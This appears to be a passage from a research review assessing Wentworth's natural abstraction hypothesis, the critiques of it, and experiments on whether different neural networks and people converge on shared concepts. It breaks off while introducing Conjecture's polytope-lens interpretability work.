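In reply to an essay from December 2021, he said he had given a probability of about 70% to both the hypothesis being true and the things people care about being natural abstractions, and that he would now say at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are a natural abstraction, partly because they vary so much between cultures. A reader later argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on having a human-like mind. If so, an AI might have an excellent concept of a human being and still lack the concepts its designers most need.

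### What would count against it?

Several readers struggled to say what evidence would refute the hypothesis. One pointed out that it concerns "most" cognitive systems, so a supporter can call any two systems that don't share a concept exceptions.

People don't all use the same concepts. One commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars as they sail. Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding this, and some thought the island was an emergency refuge. The navigators also had trouble with Western maps.

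Wentworth answered that the environment offers a roughly discrete set of abstractions, and that a learner's data and goals determine which ones it picks up. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but will quickly acquire one after a snowfall. There is also no range of concepts that are almost, but not quite, "tree".

This answer is sensible, but it weakens the prediction, because a missing concept counts as evidence against the hypothesis only if the system had the right data and an incentive to learn the concept. A fair test would have to control both, then check whether the system learns the predicted concept or something between two natural ones. For this, researchers would need a way to work out which abstractions the environment contains before they look inside the system.

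### The thermometer for abstractions

The ultimate aim of Wentworth's 2021 project was a system that would provably learn all the abstractions available in any environment from a broad class, and present them in a standard, readable form. He called it a "thermometer for abstractions". Applied to the real world, it should produce abstractions that people recognise. To test convergence, he would also need a method for checking whether a trained network had learned a given abstraction.

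He gave himself six months, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that funds such research. He already had a method that worked on linear systems, in which every effect is proportional to its cause. In April 2021 he applied it to a randomly connected network of variables with normally distributed noise. He took two distant regions of 110 variables each and calculated how they varied together. This relationship could have had up to 110 dimensions, but about 3 to 10 were enough to describe it, depending on how one counted. When he compared one region with a different neighbourhood, two of the three main dimensions stayed the same.

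That is some evidence for abstractability in a very simple system. It can't test human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network of numbers.

Wentworth also suggested that someone else simulate some physical objects as many small elements, calculate how the final state depended on each detail of the initial state, and extract the main patterns in that dependence. He guessed that each pattern would roughly correspond to one recognisable object. A reader tried this with a simple particle simulation and sped up the program enough to run hundreds of particles for more than a thousand steps, but the calculated values grew enormously even though the objects looked stable. The reader and Wentworth discussed whether invisible, small-scale chaos was the cause, but the exchange ended without a test of Wentworth's guess.

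Wentworth had hoped to handle more realistic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear, but chaos made this plan unworkable too. In a chaotic system, paths wander far away and eventually return close to where they started. Inspecting a small region can't reveal this, so local approximations can't show which information chaos will destroy. In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he called the whole linear approach a nonstarter and said he had gone back to "glacially slow theorizing".

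By then he had not run the planned experiments on realistic systems, but he had two new theorems and felt very close to a program that could take a simulation and output its natural abstractions. The 2024 and 2025 editions of *The Plan* do not report that he finished one.

### Information that survives at a distance

Wentworth was most excited about what he called the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, each equally likely, and each player mishears it 10% of the time. The original message contains one *bit* of information. The first listener gets about 0.53 bits of it, and the tenth gets less than 0.01. Only a message that every player passes on perfectly survives indefinitely.

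In a chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … where each stage depends only on the one before, the information that stage *t* carries about X₀ can never increase and can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Wentworth showed that any information remaining in the limit must be carried by quantities that stay the same from one stage to the next, such as the energy of an isolated gas.

This narrowed what the thermometer had to search for. Directly calculating the information one part of a system carries about a distant part means averaging over far too many noisy details in between. Looking for functions *f* and *g* such that *f*(one part) = *g*(the other part) is still hard, but much more manageable.

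The second theorem generalised an old result in statistics. Wentworth hoped it would show that distant parts of the world, given their summary, follow a probability distribution from a convenient family that includes the normal distribution. By 2023 he had found that his proof of a step he needed was wrong, and he thought the step itself was 80% likely to be false.

### From distance to redundancy

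The Telephone Theorem requires choosing a chain of stages, and different chains may give different summaries. Wentworth next proposed a definition that avoided this problem, in which natural abstractions depend only on *redundant* information, meaning information found in many different parts of a system.

To find it, take the speeds of all the atoms in a turning gear, pick one atom, and replace its speed with a random one that is consistent with all the others. Then do the same to another atom, and keep going. The original speed of any particular atom soon disappears. The gear's rotation speed remains, because at every step the other atoms still determine it. The amount of redundant information is then

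I(original values; values after endless resampling),

where I(A; B), the *mutual information*, is the number of bits that A gives about B.

The definition works well for gears, but a reader asked about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three objects, yet nobody could discover "three" by examining the bottle. Three is as natural a concept as any, so the definition may apply only to certain kinds of concept.

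Wentworth also tried a definition based on the smallest variable that accounts for all the dependence between the parts of a system. He argued informally that this variable, like the information that survives at a distance, must consist of redundant information. The three intuitive ideas seem to identify the same information, which is encouraging, but an argument connecting definitions can't show that any learner uses that information.

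### The 2023 critique

In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's program. They thought abstraction was important for alignment, and they turned his sketches for the two 2021 theorems into full proofs. But they disputed his statement that the core theory was "80% nailed down", because they thought key pieces were still missing.

One of these pieces is how a system represents information. Some mathematical functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If *f* is such a function and loses nothing, *f*(X) contains all the information in X by the standard measure, but nobody can in practice recover X from it. Two networks could likewise contain the same information in forms that no one could translate. Wentworth's theorems measured only how much information a system had, but alignment researchers need to find a concept and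 use it. He completely agreed with this criticism and said he had mainly worked on the problem for the past month.

The critics also complained that the definitions depend on how one divides the system into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, either particle's position reveals the side, so the information is redundant. But if one describes the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy is gone. Wentworth replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division, into patches of space and time, and that descriptions which mix distant patches are unnatural. One critic was not convinced, because physicists use centres of mass all the time.

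Their complaint about infinite limits was harder to answer. The rotation of a gear matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy, so a theorem about the information that remains at infinite distance would leave it out. The same is true of most useful concepts. Wentworth agreed again, and admitted that finite distances had proved harder than he expected.

He also conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" in describing abstractability, the claim that distant information has few dimensions, as basically proven. The theorems don't cover the number of dimensions.

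The disagreement about experiments was sharper. Almost two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis, Wentworth had published no major test of it, while other researchers were already comparing features across networks. He answered that in the summer of 2022 he had run fairly simple checks on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answers, not to produce impressive, defensible proof. Without the details he had yet to work out, it was hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

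That last point is a good reason to delay a decisive test. But it also means his high confidence came from examples and private evidence that other people could not check, and the critics were right to warn against treating the theorems as strong support for the hypothesis.

### Natural latents

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had defined *natural latents*. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the temperature behind a set of thermometer readings. In the 2024 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth writes that the biggest fault in his earlier mathematics was that it handled approximation badly, and that natural latents basically solved this.

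Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system and Λ a latent. *Mediation* means that the parts are independent once one knows the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that each part alone determines the latent:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X₁.

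Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly. The approximate version requires the remaining uncertainty to be at most a small number of bits, ε. For two parts, it also requires I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, so knowing the latent leaves almost no dependence between them.

If a coin of unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times and the first 500 flips give 300 heads, the estimated bias is 0.60, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.02. One should then expect around 300 heads in the second 500 flips too, so the two halves are far from independent. But for someone who already knows the bias, the first half doesn't help predict the second. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition exactly. It roughly meets the redundancy condition, because either half is enough to estimate it to within about 0.02.

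The bias could have infinitely many decimal places, and 500 flips will never determine them all, so the redundancy formula can only work for a rounded bias. Suppose every bias was equally likely beforehand and we round to the nearest tenth. Each half then leaves about half a bit of uncertainty about the rounded value, mostly for coins close to a boundary such as 0.55. Rounding also discards some of the information the halves share, so about half a bit of dependence remains between them even given the rounded bias. The halves share about 3.4 bits in total, so the rounded bias is a decent but imperfect natural latent. Finer rounding would reduce the remaining dependence but increase the uncertainty.

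How we divide the flips also matters. If each of the 1,000 flips were a separate part, redundancy as defined above would fail badly, because one flip doesn't reveal much about a coin's bias. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell use a looser definition, in which any 999 of the rolls give about the same estimate of the bias. They still recommend grouping the rolls into two halves, because the error bounds in their theorems grow with the number of parts. The critics' worry about the choice of parts remains, although this example has an obvious good choice.

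An exact natural latent exists only when some quantity is equal in both parts of a system and accounts for all the statistical dependence between them. A father's height helps to predict his son's, but no summary of what they share can be calculated exactly from either height, so the two heights have no exact natural latent.

### What the 2025 theorems prove

In their main theorem, Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates between the parts determines any latent that is redundant between them. Both parts contain the redundant information, and the mediating latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain that information too.

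Unlike the earlier theorems, this result still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits and redundancy to within ε₂, then the mediating latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant one. In the paper's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats. The second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Mediation is exact here, so by the theorem, the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

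Wentworth and Lorell then apply the theorem to two learners, Alice and Bob, whose models make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, so that translation is possible in principle. She has this guarantee if her latent is natural and, given the assumptions, only then. The "only then" part holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, as each accounts for everything the two share. For the guarantee to cover both cases, Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

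The assumptions are demanding. Alice and Bob must divide up what they observe in the same way, make the same predictions about it, and each use latents that fully explain how the parts are related. An actual neural network may not meet any of these conditions.

The proof also shows that the theorem is only a weak guarantee of convergence. If Bob just memorises the first 500 coin flips, he satisfies the theorem, because someone could calculate the approximate bias from his memory. But he has no concept of bias that an engineer could find and use. The theorem doesn't limit how difficult the calculation can be, so the critics' point about representation still applies.

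If Alice and Bob *both* use natural latents, each one's latent determines the other's, a result much closer to the original hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell give only informal reasons to expect real learners to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so a system that can pass on only a little information should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that every part contains, which should make it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. These are plausible ideas for experiments, but the paper reports none on trained networks.

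### An image editor that taught them little

Wentworth and Lorell had already tried to put the theory to practical use. In late 2023 and early 2024, they spent three or four months on an image editor meant to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let the user change them. If these latents matched human concepts, the edits should have felt like natural changes to the things in the picture.

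Wentworth wrote in the 2024 edition of *The Plan* that the project "did not work very well". He gave no measurements, and said the worse problem was how little he and his collaborators had learned. They had deliberately taken the easiest and crudest option at every step, so they could not tell whether the theory or the shortcuts had caused the failure. For the same reason, the failure is only slight evidence against the hypothesis. They came to regard the project as a major mistake.

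A reader asked how this compared with an experiment mentioned in *the plan 2022 update*. Wentworth said that the earlier experiment had used a small MNIST network and had succeeded to about the same degree, but that they had since raised their standards. In 2022 he had been satisfied with moving anything in the image in any natural way, but now they wanted to do things like moving one person's head.

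They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, where a good theory of summaries might let simulations run with far less computation. This work produced nothing notable. At the end of 2024 they were working on another image generator, but the 2025 edition of *The Plan* does not mention a result.

Wentworth's preference for image networks started an argument with interpretability researchers, who mostly study language models. He said he wanted to learn about physical things such as people and dogs, and that pixels relate to them more simply than words do. One researcher replied that images are a mess, while text corresponds much more naturally to concepts people already understand.

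That advantage of text is a serious drawback in a test of convergence, though. A model trained to predict human writing has to learn how people use the word "dog", even if dogs are not a natural abstraction, so researchers would probably find a dog concept inside it whether or not the hypothesis is true. A network trained only on unlabelled images would be a better test, although people still choose what to photograph.

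### Why the definition kept changing

Wentworth changed his definition of abstraction for mathematical reasons, and experiments had very little to do with it. He moved from distance to redundancy because the earlier definition depended on an arbitrary chain of stages, and from redundancy to natural latents because he needed theorems that held approximately. He gave up his first plan for experiments because of a general fact about chaotic systems, not a surprising measurement. The image editor failed after he and Lorell had settled on natural latents, and they kept the definition.

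Wentworth had no conflicting data to accommodate when he changed his definition, so this is not redefinition in the sense used for Turner's forecast about reward, where the new wording excluded behaviour that models had already shown. The new definition may even be easier to test than the old ones, because it sets conditions that a variable can fail, and the size of the failure can be measured in bits. A researcher could pick a variable inside a trained network, choose two parts of its input in advance, and measure how far the variable is from meeting each condition.

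By the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, natural latents were no longer the main focus. Wentworth still considered them a major foothold, and perhaps the only rigorous one so far, but he and Lorell were looking for the next one. He wrote that the theory explains what information a system has to pass around but explains much less about how to represent it, the gap that Chan, Lang and Jenner had pointed out in 2023. It also doesn't provide the laws that connect high-level variables, such as the gas law that relates pressure to temperature.

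One reader argued that Wentworth had moved too quickly from a few examples to a general theory, and so had lumped together things as different as a particular tree and the category "tree". The reader recommended studying many individual concepts in detail and generalising slowly.

One of the two routes Wentworth described in 2025 was to train networks of several designs on images or video of the physical world, work out what each represents, and look for what they have in common. This is close to the convergence experiment he planned in 2021, but it uses real data and does not require anyone to know the abstractions beforehand. He called the area wide open, though other groups had been comparing the insides of different networks for years.

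## Experiments on whether different networks learn the same concepts

The experiments that people cite as evidence for natural abstractions come mostly from machine learning and cognitive science, and none of the studies below was designed to test Wentworth's hypothesis. Many of them are still relevant to his convergence claim, and a few compare networks with people, which is relevant to human-compatibility.

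### Measuring how similar two networks are

Researchers compare two networks by how each arranges the same set of items, because they can't compare them activation by activation. The networks may have different numbers of activations, and even when they have the same design, the fifth activation in one may not have the same role as the fifth in the other.

Suppose a researcher shows two image networks the same 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, she lists the ten others with the most similar activations in the first network, then makes the same list for the second. If two photographs appear on both lists for a picture of a tabby cat, that picture scores 2/10, or 0.2. The overall score is

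average over all items of (number of neighbours on both lists) / *k*,

where *k* is the length of each list, here 10.

If the networks had nothing in common, each photograph on the first list would have a 10 in 999 chance of being on the second, and the expected score would be about 0.01. A score of 0.2 is twenty times that, although eight of the ten neighbours still differ.

The same method can compare an image network with a language model. The researcher gives pictures to the image network and their captions to the language model, then checks whether pictures that are neighbours in the image network have captions that are neighbours in the language model.

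This score depends only on which items are closest, not on how far apart they are. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, so it also reflects their overall arrangement. The choice of measure mattered a great deal.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known work of this kind is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks with different designs, goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and text are the shadows in this comparison. They connect the idea to a philosophical view that science converges on the truth, but do not mention natural abstractions.

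They first compared 78 image networks that differed in design, training method and data. They grouped the networks by how many standard visual tasks each could do well, then measured how many neighbours the networks in each group shared. The most capable networks resembled one another much more than the weak ones did.

They then compared image networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the image networks. This is more surprising than the first result, because the language models had learned only from text and some of the image networks had learned only from images. But the highest score for shared neighbours was just 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap reflected mostly noise or major differences.

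Huh and colleagues' colour example is easier to interpret. Language models trained on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, with similar colours close together. Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the same arrangement from photographs by counting how often colours occur near each other.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for one idealised learner, which learns to distinguish observations that occurred close together from observations paired at random. For the best such learner,

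similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))] + a constant.

If two events each make up 10% of what happens, they would occur together 1% of the time by chance. If they occur together 4% of the time, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. A learner that sees only photographs of the events and a learner that reads only reports of them would both arrive at this number, provided that every event has a unique photograph and a unique report.

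Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data does not meet that condition. A photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description captures everything about watching a solar eclipse. The theorem is also about similarities, not concepts. Two learners could assign the same similarity to every pair of observations without either having a separate internal variable for "tree", which is the sort of variable Wentworth hopes to find.

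Some philosophers accept the measurements but reject the label "Platonic". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the claim that representations align across kinds of data, but calls the Platonic version unmotivated. It objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This is a fair objection to the wording, but it doesn't affect the finding that networks converge with one another.

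### Do bigger networks only look more alike?

Wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. With CKA, two sets of unrelated random numbers look more similar as the number of activations grows relative to the number of items. Depth can raise scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Stronger language models tend to be both wider and deeper, so these effects could make them look more similar regardless of what they learned.

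Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and set a threshold that only about 5% of shuffled runs would exceed by chance. Then

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

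with anything below the threshold counted as zero. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 would shrink to 0.07, while a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would only fall to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the shared-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close together but not on the distances between them, and named this weaker claim after Aristotle.

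The negative half of their conclusion may be premature, and it is still an open question whether the overall arrangements are converging. According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, calibrating the best match across all layers can itself remove a trend, because the best match expected by chance also improves as the networks grow. In one family of language models, this calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, calibrated CKA still rose with the size of the language model.

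### What happens with millions of pictures

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a sports car may be a quite different car because the collection contains nothing closer, and two networks can easily produce the same match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. For one image network and one language model, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

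With 15 million items, the image network and the language model share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred, which is still far above the chance rate of less than one in a million. For example, among millions of cars, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the image network and a caption about the same make for the language model.

Scores stayed much higher for pairs of networks that process the same kind of data, between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the harder test alone doesn't explain the drop. One of those pairs was two sizes of the same language model, which is an easy comparison, but another was two image networks trained very differently.

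Koepke and colleagues also lengthened the lists in proportion to the collection, so that each list always held 1% of the items, and the score for pictures and text stayed about the same. With 15 million items, though, each list holds 150,000 neighbours, so the test only shows that the networks agree on broad categories. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the original drop to this change of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues would accept this description, but they deny that agreement on broad categories amounts to convergence on a shared representation.

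To check whether the captions were too short, they had a language model write descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. An image network and a language model still agreed only 51–58% as much as two image networks did on the order of all the distances between pictures.

These results count against the Platonic hypothesis more than against Wentworth's. He expects different learners to share the concept "car", and never claimed that they would rank a million cars in the same order of similarity. Agreement on categories is closer to what he predicted, but we would also expect it if people write about the same kinds of things that they photograph.

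The upward trend between language models' ability and their similarity to an image network also holds less well for newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, on tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer ones no longer followed the trend line from Huh and colleagues. Extrapolating that line predicted the newer models' similarity to the image network less accurately than using their average similarity would have. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

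Poor captions may be part of the reason. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with a recent image network on several sets of captions. With Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, the correlation between a model's general knowledge and its similarity to the image network was 0.46. With careful human-written descriptions, it was 0.66, and still 0.59 after they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. The models' mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with this similarity.

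In the same study, the best pairs of an image network and a text model scored a little above 0.3 on good captions. This was higher than the scores of two well-known systems trained to match pictures with text, but two networks of the same kind scored about 0.5. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items throughout, so they restored the trend only for the coarse kind of agreement.

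### Translating between text encoders

An older method, called stitching, tests whether one network's representations can be used in place of another's, which shared neighbours can't show. It feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers through a simple learned connection. In 2015 researchers found that two image networks trained on different photographs still worked well when joined this way, especially at the early layers.

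In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) connected networks without a learned connection. He and his colleagues described each item by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items instead of by its activations. These descriptions were often similar across two networks with quite different activations, so an encoder trained on English could work with a component trained on French. The method needs some matched items so that both networks use the same references.

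Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed that requirement too. They studied text encoders, networks that turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their system, vec2vec, learns to translate one encoder's embeddings into another's without seeing any passage embedded by both. It maps both sets of embeddings into a shared space, and it learns partly by checking that translating an embedding there and back returns the original.

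Matching concepts between two networks is a bit like matching the towns on two unlabelled maps of the same country, drawn at different angles and scales. This is possible only if the towns form nearly the same pattern on both maps.

For one pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings in batches of 8,192 and looked for the correct match in the other encoder. The translation was closest to the correct embedding 99% of the time, and the correct one had an average rank of 1.19. Without translation, its average rank was about 4,169, roughly what random guessing would give. High similarity alone is weak evidence that a translation works. A standard statistical method for matching two sets of points produced embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the correct ones, where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way, but it almost never picked out the correct match, which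 had an average rank of about 2,774.

Jha and colleagues presented this result as evidence for a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis. It is better evidence of a shared arrangement than a neighbour score of 0.16, but the two encoders had learned from human writing, and the test used the kind of text vec2vec was trained on. Koepke and colleagues note that attempts to match pictures with text without paired examples have relied on restricted settings, and that these methods do not scale to realistic data.

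### Looking for the same features

Interpretability researchers use the term *universality* for the closely related claim that different networks learn the same internal features. Some reported that the same features and small circuits form in different image networks. Others found individual units that respond to the same visual patterns across networks with different designs and training, and called them "Rosetta neurons".

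Researchers can compare language models by matching the components that sparse autoencoders find in them. They run two models on the same text, record when each component is active, and pair each component in the first model with the one in the second whose activity correlates most strongly with its own. If both models have a component that responds to legal Latin and little else, that match comes closer to a shared concept than anything a neighbour score measures.

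The method also needs more assumptions. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that the method assumes a sparse world, in which only a few underlying factors affect any one observation. If that assumption is wrong, the autoencoder may impose tidy components on a network that doesn't have them.

When researchers search thousands of components for the best match, some matches will look good by luck, just as when they search hundreds of pairs of layers. The comparison therefore needs a shuffled baseline. It also needs an upper limit, which researchers can get by training two autoencoders on the same model and measuring how well their components match. Even a very good result would be weak evidence for natural abstractions if both models were trained on mostly the same internet text.

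### Comparing networks with people and monkeys

If natural abstractions are the concepts people use, networks should resemble people as well as one another. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compares more than 200 networks with macaques, American adults and children, and the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. The researchers wanted to know whether networks that fail to behave like adults resemble earlier stages of development or evolution.

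All the groups matched pictures in three tasks, first by meaning, then by the regularity of shapes, and finally by the relations between things. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices diverged more from those of adults. But when the researchers compared internal representations, they found structure that the networks shared with every human group.

Networks can resemble people on a similarity measure and still make different choices. The choices matter more for alignment, and the networks' choices differed most from people's on the abstract tasks. Those tasks are the closer comparison for concepts such as justice and consent, which are surely more like relations between things than like shapes.

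In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes of people and neural networks to test whether models of human memory need realistic pictures or can use simple codes for what a picture contains. In each of 12 tasks, 20 people judged whether pictures in a sequence matched in category, identity or position. The researchers then measured how well each network's success on particular trials correlated with people's.

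Networks that received pictures scored about 0.2 higher on this correlation than networks that received codes, meaning they behaved more like people. The codes gave the networks the human categories directly, such as "car" and "face", but this was evidently not enough to reproduce what people do with those categories.

Even the best network agreed with people much less than two groups of people agreed with each other. Large pretrained models that process both pictures and text did the tasks about as well as people, and sometimes better, but most of the smaller networks trained on these tasks with pictures matched people's pattern of answers more closely. The large models' greater skill did not make their mistakes more like people's. This roughly fits one version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that a model's concepts become more human as it approaches human ability and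 then less human as it surpasses it. These tasks are too narrow to test that prediction.

### What else could explain the agreement?

Two networks may learn the same categories because people put those categories into the data when they chose what to photograph, what to write and which pictures to put on the internet. Comparing a language model with an image network that has never processed text rules out shared captions as the cause, but not this broader human influence.

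Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show how strongly data can determine the outcome. They solved the training of a small linear network exactly, for data with two features, shape and colour. They asked whether the step from "circle" to "square" points in the same direction for red shapes as for blue ones, and found that the cosine similarity between these two directions ends at

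(1 − √(*νₓν*ᵧ)) / (1 + √(*νₓν*ᵧ)).

Here *νₓ* and *ν*ᵧ measure how entangled shape and colour are in the inputs and in the desired outputs. If both are 0.25, the formula gives 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. The network's initial weights do not appear in the formula, so repeated training runs on the same data end with equally consistent concepts. The study concerns directions inside a single network and did not test convergence, but it shows that data alone can make separate runs end up alike.

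A defender of Wentworth could reply that this is the mechanism he had in mind, since he also thinks the environment determines which abstractions are available. That is correct, but the dispute is over whether the structure in the data came from the world or from human selection, and comparing two networks trained on human-selected data can't settle it.

Networks may also converge because they are built and trained in similar ways. Most leading image networks and language models are now transformers, and all learn by gradient descent. Huh and colleagues add that developers often aim for systems that think like people, and that the available computer chips suit some designs better than others. They expect convergence only in systems trained to do many tasks well, and think specialised ones may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

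Some image networks seem to have learned such shortcuts. Networks trained to label photographs relied more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what people do. Wentworth replied that the networks' convolutional layers would favour repeating patterns, and a defender of his hypothesis suggested that networks trained on video would rely more on shape. Both explanations are plausible, but they add to the exceptions that already made the hypothesis hard to refute.

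Adversarial examples are evidence that networks converge with each other, but also evidence against the claim that they converge on human concepts. A researcher can change an image of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, yet make a network confidently call it a gibbon. The network therefore doesn't recognise pandas in quite the same way as people do. The same altered image often fools other networks too, which suggests that the networks have learned something in common that people have not.

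### From shared geometry to shared values

A perfect score would not prove that two networks had the same concept. Suppose one network detects whether people in a photograph are happy and another detects whether they are smiling. If the people smiling in the test photographs are exactly the happy ones, the networks may arrange the photographs identically. To distinguish the two concepts, the test would need photographs in which happiness and smiling don't coincide, such as one of a miserable man smiling for a wedding portrait.

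Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods like those used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't solve it, because they record only what varies together. It suggests studying how systems use their representations in tasks. For alignment, the unusual cases matter most, since a powerful system told to make people happy might make them smile in ways nobody had photographed before.

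Few of these studies touch on values. Rusnak's *Representing Beauty* (2025) compared several image networks on photographs that people had rated for beauty. The networks shared more neighbours for beautiful photographs than for ugly or ambiguous ones. Even a network trained without text showed the effect, and Rusnak concluded that beauty has an objective basis.

A simpler explanation is that attractive photographs tend to have one clear, well-lit subject, which makes them easier for any network to place. Ruling this out would require comparing beautiful and ugly photographs that are equally clear. Networks could also share neighbours for beautiful pictures without sharing a concept of beauty, just as two people can sort the same paintings by subject without agreeing on which are good.

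Of Wentworth's three claims, convergence has gained the most support. Networks trained on the same kind of data share a good deal of structure, and even networks trained on pictures share broad categories with those trained on text. Wentworth wrote down his hypothesis in 2021, before most of these experiments. But the main rival explanation, shared human data, also makes these results likely, so they don't count as a successful risky prediction by this report's standard. In a riskier test, researchers would write down which concepts they expected to find, then train networks of very different designs on sensor data that no person had selected.

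The colour results support human-compatibility, while adversarial examples and the more abstract matching tasks count against it. He also expects that people could learn even an AI's unfamiliar concepts, but these experiments hardly test that because they mostly use pictures and tasks that people already understand.

Abstractability, Wentworth's claim about distant parts of the physical world, remains untested. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions were enough to preserve most of the similarity between an image network and a language model whose activations had thousands. Those dimensions compactly summarize what the two networks have in common, but testing Wentworth's claim requires modeling the physical system as well as the networks that learn from it.

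## Conjecture's interpretability experiments and its change of agenda

Wentworth's theory did not explain how a neural network stores what it learns. In 2022 researchers at Conjecture, a startup in London, studied that question experimentally by examining the internals of trained networks. Within a year the company had turned from these experiments to a proposal for a different way of building AI, which it announced without any experimental results.

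Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in March 2022 with five employees. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a collective that built and released open language models. Conjecture raised about $10 million that year, mostly from technology investors. Its backers included Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at the time.

Conjecture worked on three subjects at once. One team studied the insides of neural networks, and another looked for a better way to think about language models. A third worked on what the company called epistemology, which covered why alignment is hard and how researchers should approach such a problem.

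The label "conceptual program" therefore only partly fits Conjecture. Its work on the second and third subjects was mostly argument, but its engineers ran language models from the beginning. Even in its first big project, though, the interpretability team started from a mathematical picture of networks and drew predictions from it.

### Regions instead of directions

Anthropic researchers had proposed that networks store more concepts than they have units by letting the concepts' directions overlap. They called this *superposition*. A single unit may then respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, a much-studied image network, responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

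Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, doubted that directions were the right unit of description either. When they scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, keeping their direction the same, the network classified it as a cheetah. If the direction carried the meaning, scaling should only have made the original concept stronger.

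This happens because the units switch on and off. A common type, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two such units,

A = max(0, *x* − 1) and B = max(0, *y* − 2),

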